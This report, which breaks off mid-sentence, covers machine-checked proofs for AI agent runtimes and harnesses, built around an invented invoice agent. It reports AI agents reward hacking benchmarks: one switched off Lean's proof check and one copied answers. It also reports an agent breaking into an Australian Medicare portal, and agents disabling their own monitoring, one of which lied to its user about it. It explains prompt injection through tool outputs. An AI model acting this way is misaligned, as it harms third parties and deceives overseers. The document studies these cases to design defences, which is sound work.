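# Building AI agent runtimes and development harnesses with machine-checked guarantees

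## Agent runtimes, development harnesses and machine-checked proofs

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, where it can request actions, such as reading a file or making a payment, and see the results. The model produces only text. Ordinary software, called the agent runtime, reads that text, carries out the requested actions and returns the results. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will behave well on every input, but the runtime is a conventional program, and researchers in formal verification have been proving such programs correct for decades. They write down precisely what a program must or must never do, then prove mathematically that it complies. In a machine-checked proof, a separate program has accepted every step.

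Researchers have only recently applied machine-checked proofs to agents. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved a safety policy for PocketFlow, a minimalist agent runtime, and they believe theirs is the first such proof for an agent runtime.

Many engineers call the runtime a "harness". Liu, in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University, uses the word this way and distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, browsers and databases in which the agent acts) and the platform (the commercial channel that delivers the agent). Other authors use "harness" for the tools and checks within which agents write software. This report calls the first an "agent runtime", which determines whether an action happens, and the second a "development harness", which determines whether code is accepted.

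### One turn of the loop

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes the loop of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, step by step. A user types a request, for example to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The runtime builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and their parameters, a description of the folders the agent may write to, the current working directory, and finally the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model and parses the response, which streams back as a series of events.

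If the response contains only a message for the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it contains a tool call, a small structured record. In Bolin's example, the tool is "shell", and its arguments are the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file, and the folder to run it in. The runtime runs the command, appends both the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One turn may contain hundreds of these rounds.

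A tool call has no outside effect until the runtime executes it, so the natural place for a check is just before execution. Liu divides runtimes into eight layers, one of which sets the conditions under which a proposed action may become an external one. Bolin's account shows why this is hard in a general-purpose agent. The shell tool accepts any command, so one can tell little about a request's effect from its form. The sandbox, which limits what a running program can reach, covers only the shell tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user connects from other servers must enforce their own limits, and a proof about the shell path would not extend to them. A useful proof needs complete mediation, which means that every outside effect of the agent must pass through the verified software.

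When the runtime appends a tool's output to the prompt, it exposes the model to prompt injection. The output may contain a web page or a stranger's email, and the model may follow instructions in it as if the user had written them. A spending limit that exists only in the prompt therefore depends on the model following it over any conflicting instruction in its input.

### An agent that pays invoices

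Take an invented company whose agent reads supplier invoices from a mailbox and pays them. The company has four rules:

- Every payee must be on the company's register of suppliers.
- A single payment may not exceed €5,000.
- A day's payments may not exceed €20,000 in total.
- Bank details may never come from an email.

The last rule guards against an old fraud in which someone poses as a supplier and announces a new account number. An agent that reads the mailbox will see such messages too, and some may address the model directly.

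If the agent had a shell, or a browser logged in to the bank, it would be very hard to state these rules as conditions on its requests. So the runtime offers a typed action, a request in a fixed form: pay(S, A), meaning "pay supplier S the amount A". The form has no field for an account number, which the runtime looks up in the register. Write R for the set of registered suppliers and T for the total already paid today. The runtime may carry out pay(S, A) only if

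S ∈ R, 0 < A ≤ 5,000 and T + A ≤ 20,000.

The company's rules do not include the condition 0 < A, but the formula needs it. Without it, a payment of minus €5,000 would satisfy the €5,000 limit, lower the day's total and make room for more spending. The formula cannot express the rule on bank details, because that rule concerns where an account number came from, and two identical numbers can have different origins. Looking the account up in the register satisfies the rule only if no email can change the register.

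### Specification, proof and trusted base

The formula is a specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what a program must or must never do. One can prove from it, by induction, that the runtime always keeps the daily limit, T ≤ 20,000. At the start of the day T is 0, so the limit holds. Suppose it holds before some request. If the runtime refuses the request, T does not change. If the runtime pays, the new total is T + A, which the check has already shown to be at most 20,000. So the limit holds after every request, regardless of the number or content of the requests, and the proof requires no assumptions about the model.

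Suppose a programmer had written the check as T < 20,000 and forgotten to add the new amount. A tester sends five payments of €5,000. The runtime makes four and correctly refuses the fifth, so the test passes. But once payments have reached €19,000, the same code will allow another €5,000, bringing the day's total to €24,000. The proof fails for this code because the check doesn't establish that the new total is within the limit.

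Engineers have several languages for this work. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, popular among mathematicians, for writing proofs that a computer can check. Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is an older proof assistant of the same kind. Dafny is a programming language in which programmers write conditions alongside the code, and an SMT solver tries to prove that the code meets them. An SMT solver is a program that automatically decides whether any values can make certain logical formulas true. TLA+ is a language for describing a system as states and steps. Engineers mostly use it to search the system's possible states exhaustively.

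Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) each have a kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so an untrusted AI agent can write it. The development harness in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) relies on this. A coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex writes a Coq proof, the harness runs the proof assistant on it and returns any errors and unproved goals, and the agent revises the proof. The harness also stops proof steps that run too long, blocks destructive shell commands, and bans `admit`, a command that lets an author skip part of a proof.

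Proofs also give an AI system less room to cheat than tests do. David Dalrymple, who launched the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research funder ARIA, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that code can be made to pass a set of test cases without being right, whereas a proof has to cover all cases. The specification still leaves room to cheat, because an agent that writes its own can choose one that is true but useless.

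The trusted base is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but is not itself proved. Moon and Varshney list theirs as the written policy, the definitions that connect their abstract model to the concrete program, Dafny's verifier and compiler, a small piece of code that hands the language model's requests to the verified program, and the assumption that all real effects pass through the modelled interface. The list does not include the language model or its prompts. For the invoice agent, one would add the supplier register, the clock that determines when a day begins, and the bank's own software. If someone has registered a fraudster as a supplier, the agent can still pay the fraudster even though the proof holds. Ammann, in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, expects AI to speed up the search for proofs, but thinks it is still hard to get the specification and the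 assumptions right for a real system.

### What each kind of check covers

Testing checks a program only on the chosen inputs. The five payments of €5,000 were a sensible test, but they did not reveal the fault.

Model checking searches every reachable state of a finite model. An engineer modelling the invoice agent might allow three suppliers and amounts in whole thousands, then have the checker try every possible order of requests. It would find the €24,000 day quickly. Model checking is also good at finding timing faults. Suppose the company runs two copies of the runtime, and both read T = 16,000 at the same moment. Each correctly checks the value it read and approves a payment of €4,000, so the total reaches €24,000. TLC, the model checker for TLA+, prints the exact sequence of steps that leads to this total. The result applies only to the model, and Phoenix warns in *Formal Verification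 for Agent Orchestration*, a practitioner's guide, that it is worth nothing once the model and the code no longer match. Large models are also difficult to check because the number of states grows very fast. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), found none that applied model checking to agent plans as long as those for realistic software tasks, which can run to hundreds of actions.

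Deductive proof covers every value and any number of steps, and in Dafny it can apply to the code that actually runs. It takes more effort, and it has assumptions that are easy to overlook. The induction above assumes that the runtime handles one request at a time. If two copies are running, the proof does not apply until someone adds a lock or a shared ledger and proves that part as well.

Run-time checking examines each request just before the runtime would carry it out. It suits agents that plan as they go, and Dantas and colleagues rate it the most mature way of enforcing rules on agents, though its guarantees cover only a single step or a short way ahead. But a run-time check is itself code and can be wrong, as the faulty comparison T < 20,000 was. In a verified runtime, the check stops the payment, and a deductive proof shows that the check is correct for every possible request.

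### Treating the model as able to output anything

Moon and Varshney include an unpredictable model in such a proof by declaring it in Dafny as a method with no body. The declaration specifies only that the method returns an Action, so Dafny must prove that the policy holds for every possible Action. This is called "havoc". The paper's central theorem extends the result from an abstract model to the concrete runtime. For the invoice agent, the proof must hold for pay(S, A) with any S and any A. It therefore covers a model hijacked by an email, a model that deliberately deceives its operators, and any model the company installs later.

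Moon and Varshney rank safety guarantees by the range of adverse situations they cover. An empirical guarantee covers the finite set of cases that someone tried, a distributional guarantee covers inputs from a stipulated distribution, and a universal guarantee covers every value of the action type. In their ranking, red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) and monitoring a model's reasoning give empirical guarantees, alignment training gives a distributional guarantee at best, and only proofs like theirs give a universal one.

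The ranking seems fair for a question that all these methods can address, such as whether money can be sent to an unregistered account. But the methods also cover different subjects, which the ranking doesn't show. Red-teamers can look for lies, which a proof about typed actions can't detect, and Moon and Varshney put truthfulness and deception outside their scope. Their "universal" claim also covers only requests at the interface. It excludes faults in the Python interpreter, the operating system or the hardware, so they recommend a sandbox underneath.

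Even within its scope, the guarantee may be weaker than an owner expects. The verified invoice agent cannot spend more than €20,000 a day, but it can still pay a registered supplier €5,000 four times a day for goods that never arrived. A runtime that refused every payment would also meet the specification, so separate evidence is needed to show that the agent is useful.

### From the reference monitor to Safeguarded AI

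The idea of guarding an untrusted program with a small trusted one is much older than language models. In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described what became the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. Anderson required it to resist tampering, to run on every access (a property called complete mediation), and to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Proof on a realistic scale came much later, when researchers published the proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel in 2009. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, recalls that verified components, including seL4, later withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA.

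The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) is far more ambitious than guarding access to data and has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model need not be complete, but it should include every future effect relevant to the specification and be conservative where possible.

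Proving that the invoice agent will never damage the company's finances would require a model of suppliers, fraud and cash flow. It is much easier to prove that the agent never pays out more than €20,000 in a day, because the proof needs only the running total and the form of the action. Verified runtimes are feasible today largely because their guarantees are limited to claims like the daily cap.

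ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, grew out of the same thinking. The original plan was to show advanced AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs. ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. In November 2025 Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved so fast that there was little point in paying a team to train specialised ones, and the programme moved the £18m set aside for this into tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled the next round of work on cyber-physical applications, where software controls physical equipment. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had hoped to offer a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface, and events had refuted the hypothesis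 that high-risk models might not become openly available.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. It assumes that timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before and shifts the focus to making society more resilient, with cybersecurity first. ARIA is now putting £22m into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their targets include containing AI agents. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that a theory project at Oxford on the formal certification of AI agents also remains active. The programme is now closer to verified runtimes than it was in 2024, because an agent runtime is production software with a security job, the kind of program the eight cybersecurity projects aim to verify.

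### The size of the field

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work published since 2022 on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. They screened 71 records and kept 38. Of these, 15 mainly concern verification, 10 enforcement and 8 specification, with one study counted in two groups. The other 6 are surveys or foundational papers. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, underlies 13 of the studies, and theorem proving underlies 4.

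Two of those four use Dafny to check code that a language model has written. A third, AutoRocq, has an agent prove ordinary programs correct in Rocq. All three belong with development harnesses. Only VeriGuard restrains an agent in operation. It generates a piece of policy code and proves it correct in advance, then uses it as a run-time monitor. None of the four proves a runtime correct, and the PocketFlow proof is not among the 38.

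The count is approximate. When Dantas and colleagues repeated their search in September 2026, they found ten eligible works that the first search should have caught, and the second search returned only 13 of the original 38. Because the review covers work on agents' plans, its search terms could also easily miss a paper on the software that executes them. The evidence within the 38 is thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine principal claims their lowest certainty grade because each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

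## Deciding which uses justify proof

So few verified runtimes exist that an owner cannot look up what one has saved anyone else. The owner therefore has to start from a particular harm and decide separately for each one whether proof is justified. For the invoice agent, there is a good case for proving that the daily limit holds, but none for trying to prove that suppliers are honest.

### Five questions

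An owner can work through these in order:

1. How severe is the harm, and can anyone undo it?
2. Does it happen at an action that the software can see?
3. Can someone state the rule exactly?
4. How often will the code and the rule change?
5. How many deployments will share the proof?

Severity comes first because the owner can usually judge it without an engineer. If the worst mistake would waste an afternoon and can be undone by restoring yesterday's backup, tests and a log are enough, and the other questions don't matter. Leaking a medical record is different because it can't be undone.

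A proof won't work if the action doesn't pass through the runtime or if nobody can state the rule exactly. A verified runtime can refuse a payment request that passes through it, but it can't stop a person from acting on bad advice. To test whether a rule can be stated exactly, an owner might write twenty sample requests, including several borderline ones, and ask two people who know the business to mark separately which ones the software should refuse. If they disagree, nobody is ready to write the rule, although a narrower one may be possible. Even experts get rules wrong. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on the obstacles to verifying critical software, cites a 2024 paper that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

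Change and sharing mostly affect the cost. Every new feature needs its own proof and may break old ones, so code that changes weekly is a poor candidate. Size matters too. From the little data available, the essay infers that proof effort grows with the square of code size. With the seL4 kernel as the reference point, n lines of code would need about

20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years.

The formula gives 2,000 person-years for 100,000 lines and about ten person-weeks for 1,000. It is too unreliable for budgeting because it rests on a single project, leaves out the work of writing the specification and assumes no help from AI. It is still a good reason to separate the few hundred lines that determine whether an invoice is paid from the thousands that read invoices, and to prove only those few hundred.

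### A break-even sum

Take some invented figures for a firm much larger than the one with the invoices. Its agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a €3 million loss, and a proved rule would cut that expected loss by 80%. The proof then saves

0.02 × €3,000,000 × 0.8 = €48,000

a year per deployment. It costs €400,000 to produce and €50,000 a year to maintain. One deployment never recovers the cost, because upkeep alone exceeds the saving by €2,000 a year. Ten deployments save €480,000 a year, or €430,000 after upkeep, and recover the initial cost in about eleven months.

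Write N for the number of deployments, p for the yearly chance of the loss, L for its size, r for the share that the proof prevents, C for the initial cost and M for yearly upkeep. The time to recover the cost, in years, is

C / (N × p × L × r − M),

and if the bottom line is zero or negative, the owner never recovers it. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | One deployment | Ten deployments |
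|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0.9 years |
| Initial cost falls to €200,000 | Never | 0.5 years |
| Upkeep falls to €25,000 | 17 years | 0.9 years |
| Proof prevents every such loss | 40 years | 0.7 years |
| Yearly chance is 10% | 2.1 years | 0.2 years |
| Yearly chance is 1% | Never | 2.1 years |
| Yearly chance is 0.2% | Never | Never |

Doubling N, p or L has the same effect because the formula multiplies them. The number of deployments, N, can change the answer most because it has the widest range, from one to many thousands, and an owner can count it. The yearly chance, p, is much harder to know. If its true value is a tenth of the estimate, even ten deployments never recover the cost.

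Sharing also raises the question of who pays. Ten firms could each contribute €45,000 and come out €3,000 ahead in the first year. But if the code is open source, a firm that contributes nothing gets the same protection. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* describes this problem for the encryption library OpenSSL and the database MySQL, where the maintainers would bear most of the cost and every user would benefit. A vendor that sells one runtime to all ten firms can include the cost in the price.

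The expected-loss calculation treats a 2% annual chance of losing €3 million as equal to a certain loss of €60,000 a year. A firm that would be bankrupted by losing €3 million shouldn't treat them as equal, and it may reasonably buy a proof that costs more than the expected loss it prevents.

### Payments, records, clouds and machines

Payments do well on all five questions, and trading does nearly as well. Suppose a trading agent may hold at most Q shares of a company. Before approving a buy order for x shares, the runtime must count the shares the agent holds, h, and the shares in its pending buy orders, b, and require h + b + x ≤ Q. A check that omits b passes every test in which orders complete immediately. One can prove that the holding never exceeds Q, but not that the loss on it stays below a given amount, because the price may fall after the runtime approves the order.

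For health and government records, the main harm is disclosure, which is irreversible. The runtime can take the patient's identifier from the clinician's login instead of from the model. Developers can then prove that an agent working on one patient's case never retrieves another patient's record, but they can't prove that its summary includes everything the clinician needs to know.

An agent that administers cloud servers can delete a company's database with one command. If the agent has typed actions and no shell, developers can prove that it never deletes a database marked "production" without a person's approval. They can't prove that a permitted settings change won't cause an outage, because that depends on traffic and on other companies' programs. Cloud services change often, so the proofs need more upkeep, but that work can be spread across the many customers who share each service.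 AWS engineers have avoided some of the work by verifying a system's design instead of all its code. They found that this helped them think more clearly about the design and gave them the confidence to try more aggressive optimisations.

Industrial controllers and robots can kill people, and attackers are already interested in them. According to Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into water infrastructure that serves more than five million people around Monterrey. For a robot arm, one can prove that the software never commands more than a set speed while a sensor reports someone nearby, but not that nobody gets hurt, since the sensor may fail or the person may trip. Control code that stays the same for years suits proof. However, operators who must avoid downtime are slow to install even critical security patches,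 and the same caution can keep verified code out.

### AI developers' own tests

AI developers use agents' scores on automated tasks to train and evaluate models. The scores become unreliable for both purposes when an agent raises its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 456 recorded runs from three public benchmarks and found reward hacking in 314 (69%). They selected the 456 runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which someone had elicited the cheating, so the 69% doesn't estimate how often agents cheat in general. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so a check at the start would miss it.

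BenchShield models every run as the same sequence: setup, the agent's work, handoff of the result, scoring, collection of the score, and release of logs. It has six exact rules:

- The agent never sees hidden answers.
- The agent never alters anything that belongs to the scorer.
- Only declared files pass from the agent to the scorer.
- The reported score comes from the scorer's own output.
- A crash or timeout never counts as a pass.
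- Nothing protected or left over leaks through logs or into later runs.

Zheng and colleagues wrote these properties in TLA+ and used TLC to confirm that safe configurations never violate them and that an honest run can still finish. They also switched protections off, which should make TLC produce a trace of the resulting violation. These checks validate only the finite model, so separate evidence is needed that the real servers behave as modelled. The model includes a seventh property only as a question for review: whether the score means what the benchmark's designers intended.

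For a modelled system, one can prove that the score comes only from the trusted scorer, but not that a high score reflects an honest solution. Two of the runs got full marks without one. In the first, the task was to prove a theorem in Lean. The agent put a setting in its source files that switches off the kernel's check, then supplied an invalid proof. The scorer ran in its own isolated environment, but it rebuilt the project with that setting included. An exact rule would stop this: no file from the agent may change the checker's settings. In the second run, the agent had to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. It found the answers in a public repository, downloaded them and submitted them. One could block that repository, but the answers might also be somewhere else, and the submitted file looks the same whether the agent copied the answers or worked them out.

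This use scores well on sharing. The sequence and its rules stay the same from task to task, so one model works for every benchmark that a developer converts to the required format.

### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had submitted commands through the portal's public page, without an account or password, and the server had run them. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small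 test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The delay is a reason to check requests before agents send them.

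The simplest such check is a list of permitted websites, and one can prove that a runtime never contacts a site outside it. But an agent researching medical spending had good reason to visit a portal that publishes Medicare statistics, so the list might well have included that portal. A stricter runtime would offer a typed action such as get_report(item, year), with both values drawn from fixed lists. The agent could then have requested any published table, but it would have had no field for writing instructions to the server. Someone would have to write an action like this for every site, which isn't feasible for an agent that researches the open web. The rule people most want, "never enter a system without authorisation", is not exact enough to prove, because nothing in a request shows whether its sender has permission.

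Services Australia could also have proved that its own portal never runs a visitor's input as instructions, which would have protected it from this kind of attack, whoever attempted it.

We can't tell which of these OpenAI lacked, because the passages that Information Age quotes from OpenAI's email describe what the agent reached but not its tools or network rules. OpenAI may have had a rule that failed, a rule that allowed the portal, or no rule. If the agent had a shell and an open network connection, a proof about typed actions would have been worthless until someone closed that route.

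### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, reported by OpenAI in October 2026, in which agents weakened the systems that monitor them. On 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching the company's Slack history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts. The other case came to light on 6 October. An agent migrating a program removed its monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

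The incidents happened during internal coding tasks, and Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. That rating seems fair for the direct damage, since people can switch alerts back on. But monitoring is meant to catch other harms, so the severity depends on what else an agent does while monitoring is off.

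"No action by the agent may change the alert settings" is an exact rule. If every change to those settings has to go through a verified runtime, one can prove that the runtime enforces the rule. Even then, the agent could misread the instruction about Slack, and the alerts would still go out.

The migration is harder because the monitoring was part of the program the agent was told to rewrite. A development harness could reject any change that deletes the call to the monitor, but an agent could keep the call and pass the monitor nothing useful. Monitoring would be safer in the runtime, outside any code the agent can edit. One could then prove that every action reaches the log. No rule about actions covers the false statement to the user, but the log would expose it.

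ABC News doesn't describe the agents' permissions or say where OpenAI kept the alert settings, so it's unclear whether a rule like this would have been a small change or a redesign. OpenAI says it has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, but the proof wouldn't depend on having one.

### Is proof worth its cost?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI will make formal verification mainstream. For most systems, Kleppmann wrote, the expected cost of bugs has been lower than the cost of the proofs that would remove them, partly because users rather than developers bear the cost of bugs. AI changes this because language models are getting good at writing proofs, and their mistakes do little harm because the proof checker rejects them. AI also writes more and more code, and Kleppmann would rather have it prove that code correct than have people review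 it. Writing the specification then becomes the hard part. It still takes expertise but is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

In the break-even calculation, cutting the initial and upkeep costs tenfold has the same effect as ten times as many deployments, so a single firm recovers its money in about eleven months. Cutting only the initial cost would not let that firm break even, because it would lose €2,000 a year on upkeep even if the first proof were free. The most important question for a sole owner is therefore whether AI can repair proofs as the code changes. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will help with this, and gives a most plausible overall speed-up of three to ten times in the next few years without a major effort. That estimate relies on results from 2025 and earlier, and may well be too low. Galois cites more recent work in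 which AI systems helped solve long-standing Erdős problems and translated modern Fields Medal-winning proofs into Lean.

Kleppmann also calls it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker. The cheating Lean run suggests that this holds only if the agent can't change the checker's settings, since that agent got the kernel's check switched off rather than getting the kernel to accept an invalid proof.

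For most software, though, tests and a sandbox are probably enough. Most bugs do damage that someone can repair, and people often don't adopt verified software. Developers spent ten years on miTLS, a verified program for encrypted connections, yet far more people use the unverified OpenSSL. Isolation can also remove much of the risk cheaply. Zheng and colleagues examined six protective measures against the cheating in their collection. They found that, for each of the first four rules, running the scorer in a separate environment would by itself prevent the cheating in 82–95% of the affected tasks. If a sandbox removed four fifths of the risk in the break-even sum, the yearly chance would fall to 0.4%, and ten deployments would need almost nine years to recover the cost of a proof. An owner should install the sandbox first and then do the break-even sum with the remaining risk.

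Galois replies that defenders need to find every bug because attackers need only one good one. Its example is Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos and other models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months. Galois is promoting its own verification work. Its example supports both sides, since years of testing missed those bugs and better testing then found them.

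A better reply is that a sandbox limits what a program can reach but doesn't control how the program behaves within those limits. None of the six measures affected scorers that count a crash as a pass, although an exact rule covers that fault. Likewise, the invoice agent with the faulty comparison could exceed its daily spending limit inside a perfect sandbox.

### Harms that nobody can write down

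Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that physical and semantic harms cannot be specified. Nobody has a formula for whether a robot injures someone, which depends on bodies, floors and worn brakes, or for whether a message deceives, which depends partly on what its reader already believes. Even for an ordinary web browser, it is very hard to anticipate every behaviour people will want, and AI can help them formalise what they want only once they know it.

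One answer is to prove a narrower property, such as that a robot obeys a speed limit near people. This doesn't require a definition of injury, but it should make injuries rarer and milder. Another answer is to use a world model to bound the probability of harm, as *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes. Such a model may be feasible for a robot in a fenced cell, but it seems infeasible for a busy hospital ward, and even more so for a reader's beliefs.

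For questions of meaning, Zheng and colleagues collect evidence from the servers and give it to AI auditors, whose labels can flag a run but can't alter the recorded events. In 144 test runs, the system withheld a verdict on 18 and was right on 96% of the rest. It certified none of the deliberate cheats as clean, but it labeled three honest runs as cheating. A language model that saw only the transcript was 36% accurate. These results are useful, but they measure accuracy on one set of tasks, and an agent that cheats in a new way may fool the auditors more often.

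Dickson's objection holds for these harms as a whole. An owner can quantify how much it matters for a given use by estimating the share of the expected loss that the exact rule prevents, which is 80% in the break-even calculation. That estimate has to come from past losses, incident reports or expert judgement, because the proof provides no evidence for it. If the rule prevents only 20%, each deployment saves €12,000 a year, and ten deployments take almost six years to recover the cost.

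## Proving the action loop safe for any model output

Once an owner has chosen a harm to prevent and an exact rule, a programmer can start on the runtime by listing the actions the model may request and the effects the software could have on the outside world. The programmer then proves that no sequence of these actions causes a forbidden effect.

### Two lists for the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has three typed actions besides pay(S, A): read(i) returns the text of invoice i, ask(q) sends question q to the finance team, and stop() ends the run. The list of effects should start from what the machine could do rather than from these actions, because it must include effects that no action should cause.

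| Outside effect | Action that may cause it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Money leaves the bank account | pay | S ∈ R, 0 < A ≤ 5,000 and T + A ≤ 20,000 |
| The finance team receives a message | ask | None |
| Anyone else receives a message | None | Never allowed |
| The supplier register changes | None | Never allowed |
| The machine contacts an unlisted server | None | Never allowed |

Filling in the table can reveal unexpected effects. For example, an emailed invoice may include an image stored on the sender's server. If the routine behind read(i) fetches the image, it contacts an unlisted server, which violates the condition in the last row. The programmer must either stop the routine from fetching images or allow the effect and write a condition for it.

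The payment row is feasible to prove because pay has only two fields, and the code that handles them either refuses the request or sends one instruction to the bank. A fifth action, run(c), which runs any shell command c, could cause every effect in the table. The programmer would have to prove that no command c leads to a wrong payment, and no general method can decide this, since c may start an arbitrary program. Blocking commands that contain the bank's address achieves little, because a command can assemble the address from pieces.

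Coding agents with a shell usually rely on case-by-case decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask the user before it runs a shell command or have a classifier review the command instead. Users can also write rules that allow or block particular commands. According to lecture slides from UT Austin, such rules govern tool calls but not the processes those calls start, and command-blocking patterns are guardrails against accidents. Moon and Varshney likewise conclude that when the interface includes a general shell, a proof's guarantee is only as good as whatever limits the shell. One could still prove that the runtime starts every command inside a sandbox, but the sandbox would then have to provide the protection.

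An action that looks narrow can still let an agent run arbitrary code. For example, a coding agent might have a run_tests() action that takes no arguments. If the agent can edit the tests, run_tests() runs whatever code the agent put in them.

### The model as an arbitrary function

Moon and Varshney's proof uses havoc, the technique described earlier, to allow for any action the model might return at each step. Verification languages had havoc long before anyone applied it to language models.

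The proof allows the model to be any function from the history so far to the next action. This includes a model that behaves well for a hundred steps and then attempts a theft, because the function can depend on everything that has happened. Language models also choose their words partly at random, but if all the random draws are fixed in advance, the model becomes an ordinary function. The proof holds for every function, so it holds for every set of draws.

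Tools are unpredictable too. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) represents a run's uncertainty as one possibly infinite sequence of all model and tool responses, in order. A proof for the invoice agent should likewise cover any reply from the bank, including "failed" for a payment that went through.

### A short model and a real program

Moon and Varshney give two models of the runtime, a short abstract one that a person can read and a concrete one of the program. Both are labelled transition systems, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, a set of boundary events (the outside effects, as the model represents them), an initial state, and a relation that determines which steps are possible. In a step, the system starts in state s, receives action a, produces event e and ends in state s′.

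For the invoice agent, the abstract state can be just the day's total, T, which starts at 0. When the model requests pay(S, A), there are two cases:

- If S ∈ R, 0 < A ≤ 5,000 and T + A ≤ 20,000, the event is transfer(S, A) and the new state is T + A.
- Otherwise the event is "nothing" and the state stays at T.

The other actions produce no transfer and leave T unchanged. The safety policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on a whole step. If e is transfer(S, A), the policy requires S ∈ R, 0 < A ≤ 5,000 and s′ = s + A ≤ 20,000. For any other event, it requires s′ = s. The equations are necessary because, if the policy required only s′ ≤ 20,000, a program that never updated its total would satisfy it while spending without limit.

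Every combination of state and action must have at least one possible step, even if that step does nothing. The theorem covers only runs that continue forever, so if the system could get stuck on a strange request, the theorem would not cover that run, including the payments made before it got stuck.

The program is more complicated. Suppose it keeps a ledger L, a list of the day's bank instructions, each with an account number n and an amount of c cents. Its event is instruct(n, c). To compare the two systems, the programmer defines what counts as a match:

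- T matches L when the amounts in L add up to 100 × T cents.
- transfer(S, A) matches instruct(n, c) when n is the registered account of S and c = 100 × A.

The program refines the abstract model if three conditions hold:

1. The two initial states match.
2. Whenever the program takes a step from a state that matches an abstract state, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, a matching event and a matching state afterwards.
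3. For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the program's step satisfies the program's own policy.

An empty ledger adds up to 0, so the first condition holds. The second would fail if a programmer confused euros with cents and sent a hundred times the intended amount, because no abstract step has a matching event. The third translates the result into the program's terms: every instruction goes to a registered account, and the ledger total never exceeds 2,000,000 cents.

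### The soundness theorem

The theorem assumes that the abstract model satisfies its policy for every sequence of actions and that the program refines the abstract model. Together, these assumptions imply that every step of the program satisfies the program's policy, regardless of what chooses the actions.

The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary run of the program with an arbitrary model. By condition 1, the abstract system starts in a state that matches the program's. By condition 2, each time the program takes a step, the abstract system can take a step with the same action, and the two end in matching states. The abstract system therefore has a run with exactly the actions the model chose. Because the abstract system is safe for every sequence of actions, every step of that run satisfies the abstract policy. By condition 3, every step of the program then satisfies the program's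 policy.

This argument does not depend on how the model chose its actions. For the invoice agent, the first assumption is the induction on T from the start of the report, and most of the new work is proving condition 2 for the real code.

### Complete mediation

The theorem covers events in the model, but the company needs to protect the money in its account. Moon and Varshney connect the two with a corollary. If each externally visible effect of the deployed runtime corresponds to an event in the concrete model, then every such effect satisfies the policy. This condition is complete mediation, which they call effect exclusivity. The Dafny proof can't establish the condition, because it depends on what else the agent's machine can do. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses a similar induction, in which a solver blocks any request that contradicts the rules, and makes the same assumption.

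Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, break the assumption into conditions that an engineer can check. In their system, an agent must attach a formal proof to each tool call, and a program called the Airlock checks the proof before running the call. Like Moon and Varshney, they prove their guarantee for every agent, and they have formalised it in Lean. By "the agent" they mean the model, the code that drives it and any process that either of them starts. They require that:

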